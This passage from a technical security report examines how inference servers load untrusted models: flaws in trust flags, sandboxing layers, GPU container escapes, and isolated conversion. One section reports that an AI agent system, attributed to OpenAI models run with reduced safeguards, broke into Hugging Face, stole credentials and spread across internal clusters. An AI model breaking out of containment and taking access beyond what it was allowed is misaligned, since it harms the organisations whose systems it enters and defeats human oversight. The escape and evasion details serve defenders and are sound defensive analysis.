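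| The model's settings file supplied True | CVE-2026-5241 | No |

### Whether these are ordinary bugs

Defenders of the flag can make a good case that these are ordinary bugs. Developers have released fixes for every flaw except SGLang's, and the fixes didn't remove anything that legitimate users needed. The developers of vLLM, transformers and Diffusers also treat a bypass of the flag as a vulnerability, whereas Google's security team does not treat a bypass of Keras's safe mode as one. The reports may have clustered within eight months partly because more researchers had started looking.

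Moving the check to the point of import is a better fix than deleting one faulty class. If the transformers function that imports model code had checked the flag itself and treated a missing value as a refusal, vLLM's first two flaws would probably have caused errors instead of letting an attacker's code run.

Even a correctly placed check fails if another part of the program gives it the wrong value, as happened in four of the ten flaws. The check must also cover every import, including kernels, which transformers loaded through a separate package.

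Transformers still had a misplaced consent check after its other fixes. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (September 2026) describes how versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 copied one kind of Python file from a model's repository to disk before asking the user for permission. Transformers didn't run the file without permission, so this wasn't a full bypass, but it left a stranger's code in the folder where the library keeps downloaded modules.

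The defenders are therefore right about most of the individual flaws, but that doesn't make the flag reliable. The best reason for caution is that vLLM's developers fixed the flag twice within a few months and it still didn't work for every model. Leaving the flag off is still worthwhile, since it blocks the simplest attack and has no downside for most operators, but it isn't enough to justify loading a model from a stranger.

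### What would settle the question

A library could let only one function import downloaded code, and that function could read the operator's choice from a single setting fixed when the server starts. Neither a model's settings nor any other part of the program should be able to change that choice. A line containing `trust_remote_code=True` would then have no effect on a server whose operator had refused remote code. An automated test could also reject new code that imports a model's files in any other way.

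Researchers could test such a design without waiting for another accidental discovery. For every architecture the library supports, they could build a model with a harmless Python file in each place the library might look for one, then load it with the flag off and see whether any of the files ran. The test should include models inside other models, tokenizers, kernels and local folders, where the flag failed before. If new architectures kept passing for a year or two, the claim that these failures were ordinary bugs would be much more convincing. Diffusers is a good place to start because its check has been at the point of import since version 0.38.0.

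Developers could also offer a build of the server that has no functions for importing a model's code and doesn't include the `kernels` package, so there would be no flag to override. This build couldn't run models that need their own Python, but those are a small minority on Hugging Face. Pickled weights would still need separate protection.

An operator can get close to this today by downloading a model in advance, deleting every Python file in it, and loading the copy on a server that can't reach the internet. For people who can't upgrade Diffusers, its maintainers recommend the milder step of checking the copy for unexpected Python files before loading it. All ten flaws needed a Python file from the model's own folder or from another repository, so deleting the files and blocking downloads should have stopped them all, unless the server already had the malicious code in a cache. A model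 that needs its own code will fail to load, which is the intended result of refusing remote code.

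## Whether sandboxing contains a hostile model

If a trust flag fails, or an operator turns it on for the wrong model, the damage depends on what the model's code can reach. A sandbox can keep that code away from the host machine and other programs, but not from the data the model must process. GPU access also weakens most sandboxes.

### What loaded code can reach

On the hospital's transcription server, a handler with no sandbox runs inside the serving process and can reach:

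- the weights of its own model, and of any other model in the process
- the recordings that every user sends, and the transcripts that go back
- passwords and cloud credentials in files, environment variables or the cloud metadata service
- other machines on the hospital's network
- the GPU driver, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system

A sandbox must let the model access its weights and the recordings, but it can block access to the passwords and the hospital's network. The model probably also needs the GPU, which causes most of the difficulty.

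### User accounts, containers and system-call filters

The weakest layer is an ordinary user account, like the one in Triton's images. It stops loaded code from changing system files or reading other accounts' private files. The code can still read any password that the server can read, and connect to any machine that the server can.

Linux hides other programs' files and processes from a container and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting virtual machines quickly, points out that one kernel flaw can compromise every customer on the server.

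PyTorch warns that running TorchServe in a container "does not guarantee isolation" from a hostile archive. It doesn't explain why, but the main reason is probably that the container shares the host's kernel.

System-call filters reduce how much of the kernel a program can use. A Linux feature called seccomp lets a running process give up some kinds of system call, and a newer one, Landlock, lets it give up access to files and networks. The process can't regain these rights. Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*, used both to protect a website that runs scientific software on strangers' input without requiring a login. An inference server could likewise start up normally, then give up everything it no longer needs before it imports a model's code.

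*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that sets such limits without administrator rights or a container image. It can also control which web requests a program may make. Wang and Zheng built it for code that AI agents run on developers' machines, so it would need testing with an inference server.

A GPU makes these filters harder to write. Programs send commands to the GPU driver through the `ioctl` system call, so the filter has to allow it. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes `ioctl` as a source of many bugs in any kernel. A filter can allow some `ioctl` commands and block others, but its author has to know which ones each version of the driver needs.

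### gVisor and small virtual machines

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between a program and the real one. The second kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry, and it handles most system calls itself instead of passing them on. A seccomp filter restricts the Sentry too, so an attacker who takes it over still can't use most of the host's kernel.

GPU commands are the exception because gVisor forwards them to NVIDIA's driver on the host with very little checking. It forwards only commands on a list that its developers compiled by running many GPU programs, so a hostile model cannot reach a driver flaw in an unlisted command. The developers describe gVisor as "much less effective" against flaws in listed commands, and they tell operators to keep the driver up to date. gVisor supports only certain driver versions, so an operator may have to update it before updating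 the driver.

Containers can also leak information through files they share. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that gVisor doesn't necessarily make a private copy of a file stored on the host. The paper describes leaks between containers, and between virtual machines, through the host's cache of recently used files. Giving each customer separate copies of model files should help, but would take much more storage and memory for large models.

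A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Small virtual machines start quickly enough to use for a single task. Amazon built one, Firecracker, to run short programs for its Lambda service. But according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), Firecracker leaves out GPU support to save memory and start faster.

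Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, can give a virtual machine direct access to a GPU. The GPU driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so a flaw in it doesn't immediately expose the host. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* recommends this setup for untrusted code, but as of March 2026 the software allowed only one whole GPU per container. A model that needed several GPUs therefore couldn't run this way, and small models in separate virtual machines couldn't share a GPU.

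### What confinement costs

Published measurements cover only parts of the problem. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives figures for gVisor with AI agents in healthcare. *MaLV-OS* (2025) measured training in virtual machines with direct GPU access, and dstack compared inference in a virtual machine with inference on bare hardware.

Two other studies measured confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider can't read it. *EnclaveX* (2026) used Triton to serve a Llama model. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly swapped language models in and out of one GPU.

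| Layer | Hardware and workload | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | AI agents on Kubernetes, with no local GPU model | About 20–40% on sequential file reads, and 2–5 milliseconds per new connection | *Caging the Agents* |
| Virtual machine with direct GPU access | Training on two machines, with different numbers of GPUs | 13% on average, rising with the number of GPUs | *MaLV-OS* |
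| Virtual machine with direct GPU access | Inference on one AMD MI300X | Almost none | dstack |
| Confidential virtual machine | Llama 3.1 8B on one NVIDIA H200 | 35.0–62.8% in tokens per second | *EnclaveX* |
| Confidential virtual machine | Several language models taking turns on one NVIDIA H100 | About 31–41% of throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

*Caging the Agents* dismisses the slower file reads because its agents seldom wait for files, but loading a model is mostly reading files. If the same slowdown applied, weights that normally take a minute to read would take 72 to 84 seconds. Most operators could accept that, although it would matter more on a server that constantly swaps models.

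gVisor probably adds much less overhead after the model has loaded. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) explains that GPU programs make relatively few system calls and exchange most of their data with the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead. This is plausible, but gVisor's guide calls the overhead "negligible" without giving a measurement.

The virtual-machine results are encouraging for a model that fits on one GPU. They are weaker evidence for large language models, because *MaLV-OS* found that the overhead grew with the number of GPUs, and it measured training rather than inference. A company that rents out AMD machines supported dstack's benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful.

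Confidential computing causes the largest slowdown of the options and is the wrong defense against a hostile model. It protects a virtual machine from the host, but a hostile model is already inside the virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's confidential mode. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to encrypting and decrypting models as they load, so servers that change models often would slow down the most.

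### Escapes from GPU containers

A container normally can't access the host's GPU. When the container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs privileged code on the host to give it access. Bugs in that code have repeatedly let attackers escape containers.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a malicious container image take full control of the host. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 and affected versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz had reported a similar escape in 2024. *NVIDIAScape* concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and advises adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine.

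To exploit CVE-2025-23266, an attacker had to supply the container image, so the hospital's malicious handler couldn't have used it. Someone allowed to deploy a KServe custom predictor could have, because KServe lets them choose the image. An operator who accepts models from strangers but builds every image in-house was therefore much safer from this flaw than Wiz's warning about systemic risk might suggest.

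Other flaws in the toolkit are closer to the case of a hostile model. In February 2025, the Zero Day Initiative described a gap between check and use, like the ones in Diffusers, that let an attacker already running code in a container run code on the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* covers another such gap, in toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, that could lead to code execution and higher privileges. NVIDIA has fixed these flaws, but an operator who relies on containers alone should expect more.

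Some attacks target the GPU's memory chips. Rapidly accessing some memory cells can flip bits in nearby ones, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUBreach* (2026), an ordinary GPU program used Rowhammer to reach other programs' GPU memory and then take control of the host. The attack worked despite the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a device can use.

Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer harder but doesn't rule it out. *GPUThor* (2026) found 27 usable bit errors on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched on. One allowed an attack even with the IOMMU enabled. The other 26 gave control of the host only with the IOMMU disabled, which is a common default on Ubuntu, according to the paper.

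gVisor can't prevent bit flips, because, as Perot writes, the driver and the hardware enforce isolation on the GPU itself. But *GPUBreach* concerns GPUs with GDDR memory, the type in the A6000. The H100 and H200 use another type, so these results don't show that the same attacks would work on them. Both attacks also take far more skill than reading a password from an environment variable, which is what most attackers would try first.

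### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began on a data-processing worker. Like an inference server, the worker processed files from strangers, and some of those files could make it run code.

According to Hugging Face, code run through a malicious dataset let the intruder move from the worker to the node, the machine running it. Over a weekend, the intruder used stolen cloud and cluster credentials to spread to several internal clusters. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with public models.

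The intruder was an AI agent system. Zaban and Shani report that OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation.

The worker was already in a container. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later technical account according to which the processing code ran in production Kubernetes pods. The intruder obtained secrets and tokens from the pod's environment and later moved into the cluster, the cloud metadata service and the internal network.

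Hugging Face didn't disclose what failed between the worker and the node, so the break-in isn't evidence that gVisor or a virtual machine would have failed too. It is stronger evidence for keeping credentials out of any container that processes untrusted files and blocking that container's access to the metadata service. Both precautions have almost no effect on speed.

Hugging Face closed the two features that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. It also introduced stricter rules for what may run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

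### Data that stays inside the sandbox

Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't keep the hospital's malicious handler from compromising the recordings. gVisor's *Performance Guide* similarly notes that sandboxing a database may bring little benefit, because the users' data is already inside the sandbox.

Blocking network access makes stolen data harder to send out, but the handler still controls the server's replies. If the handler's author can also send requests to the server, the handler could save other people's recordings and return them in a reply to the author. This exchange would look like ordinary traffic to a firewall.

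If a company loads its private weights into the same process as a stranger's tokenizer or handler, that code could copy the weights. The company could instead run the tokenizer in a separate process, since it needs only the text and usually doesn't need a GPU, but the tokenizer would still see every prompt.

Giving each customer a separate server limits a theft to one customer's data but reduces GPU sharing. PyTorch leaves this decision to operators, telling those who run several TorchServe models with shared memory to make sure the models can't read each other's data.

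*Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes a system that keeps users' data apart within a single language-model server by tracking how data moves through the GPU and encrypting users' tokens. On an NVIDIA A800, it reduced throughput by up to 2.3% in one serving system and 4.1% in a vLLM-based one. That overhead is low enough to make the system attractive, but an operator would want to see it tested against a model that brings its own code before relying on it to contain one.

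### Converting a model in isolation

An operator can often avoid running a stranger's code on the inference server at all. For a pickled model, the process would be:

1. Copy the model to a temporary virtual machine that has no credentials and no network access.
2. Load the model there, which runs any code hidden in the pickle.
3. Save only the weights, in safetensors format.
4. Copy that one file out and delete the virtual machine.
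5. Load the weights on the inference server, using architecture code that the operator already trusts.

Conversion normally doesn't need a GPU, so the operator can run it in a small virtual machine like Firecracker and keep the hostile code away from the GPU driver. The virtual machine also adds overhead only once, before the model starts answering requests.

The hostile code can write anything into the output file. The server should therefore accept only safetensors, check that the arrays have the expected names and sizes, and treat the file as untrusted. The code could also alter the weights, but their author could have done that before publishing them.

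*PickleBall* reports that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle in 2025, and that 15% of those wouldn't load under restrictive loading policies. Isolated conversion would be most useful for the models that wouldn't load, which are about 7% of popular models. Some of them probably store their architecture in the pickle along with their weights, so the operator would have to find or write trusted code for the architecture.

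Hugging Face runs an online service that converts PyTorch models to safetensors. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), anyone can ask it to convert any public repository, and it then sends the new file to the repository's owner as a proposed change. This spares users from opening the pickle themselves, but the service needs a strong sandbox because it opens pickle files from untrusted sources.

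Conversion doesn't help when a new architecture's Python code has to run for every request. The operator then has to review the code, confine it on the inference server, or refuse the model.

An isolated machine is also a good place to watch what a model does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads a model, gives it made-up inputs and links each system call to the operation that caused it. An ordinary sandbox log doesn't show whether a call came from the model, the library or the surrounding system. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds.

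The tool that Digregorio and colleagues tested on Hugging Face's models is also quick. On a laptop without GPU acceleration, the average delay varied by library and stage, but was at most about 2.3 seconds for setup and 3.2 seconds for tracing. However, its method of intercepting system calls is too slow for a busy server, and the researchers recommend a different method for continuous monitoring.

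A test run in a sandbox can miss code that waits for a particular input. Digregorio and colleagues say that their tool has no defence against models that try to evade monitoring, although they know of no real models that do. An operator who copies a model's code to the server after a clean test therefore still needs a sandbox there. If the operator copies only the weights, any delayed attack in the code doesn't reach the server.

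### Tests for shared servers

Researchers could measure how often hostile models escape the sandbox and how many legitimate models still work under strict limits. Whether sandboxing is good enough for customers who share a server depends on both.

Operators could start with past flaws in NVIDIA's driver and count how many an attacker could have reached through the commands that gVisor allows. If gVisor would have blocked nine out of ten, it would be a reasonable choice for sharing GPUs between departments of one company. If it would have blocked only a third, customers who don't trust each other should have separate virtual machines and GPUs.

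A cloud company could also invite security researchers to load any model they like onto a copy of its real service, with decoy secrets on the host and in neighbouring customers' containers. The copy should use the same GPUs as the real service, and the test should include GPU memory attacks from inside a virtual machine. The company should pay researchers for each secret they extract, and publish which layer failed. A year without an escape would be good evidence of containment if skilled people had tried.

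To measure compatibility, researchers could run the most popular models that need custom code with no network access, no credentials and read-only model files, then count how many fail. Digregorio and colleagues' results suggest few would, but their large scan didn't cover repositories with custom Python.

Tests of sandboxing overhead should run the same inference server and models in a container, in gVisor and in a virtual machine, on one GPU and on eight. VG and PS (2025) offer a starting point in *GPU-Virt-Bench*, which has 56 measures of the speed and isolation of shared GPUs. They note that Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's way of dividing one GPU in hardware, is available only on expensive data-centre GPUs. gVisor's guide lists the device files used mainly for MIG as unsupported, so an operator may have trouble combining the two.
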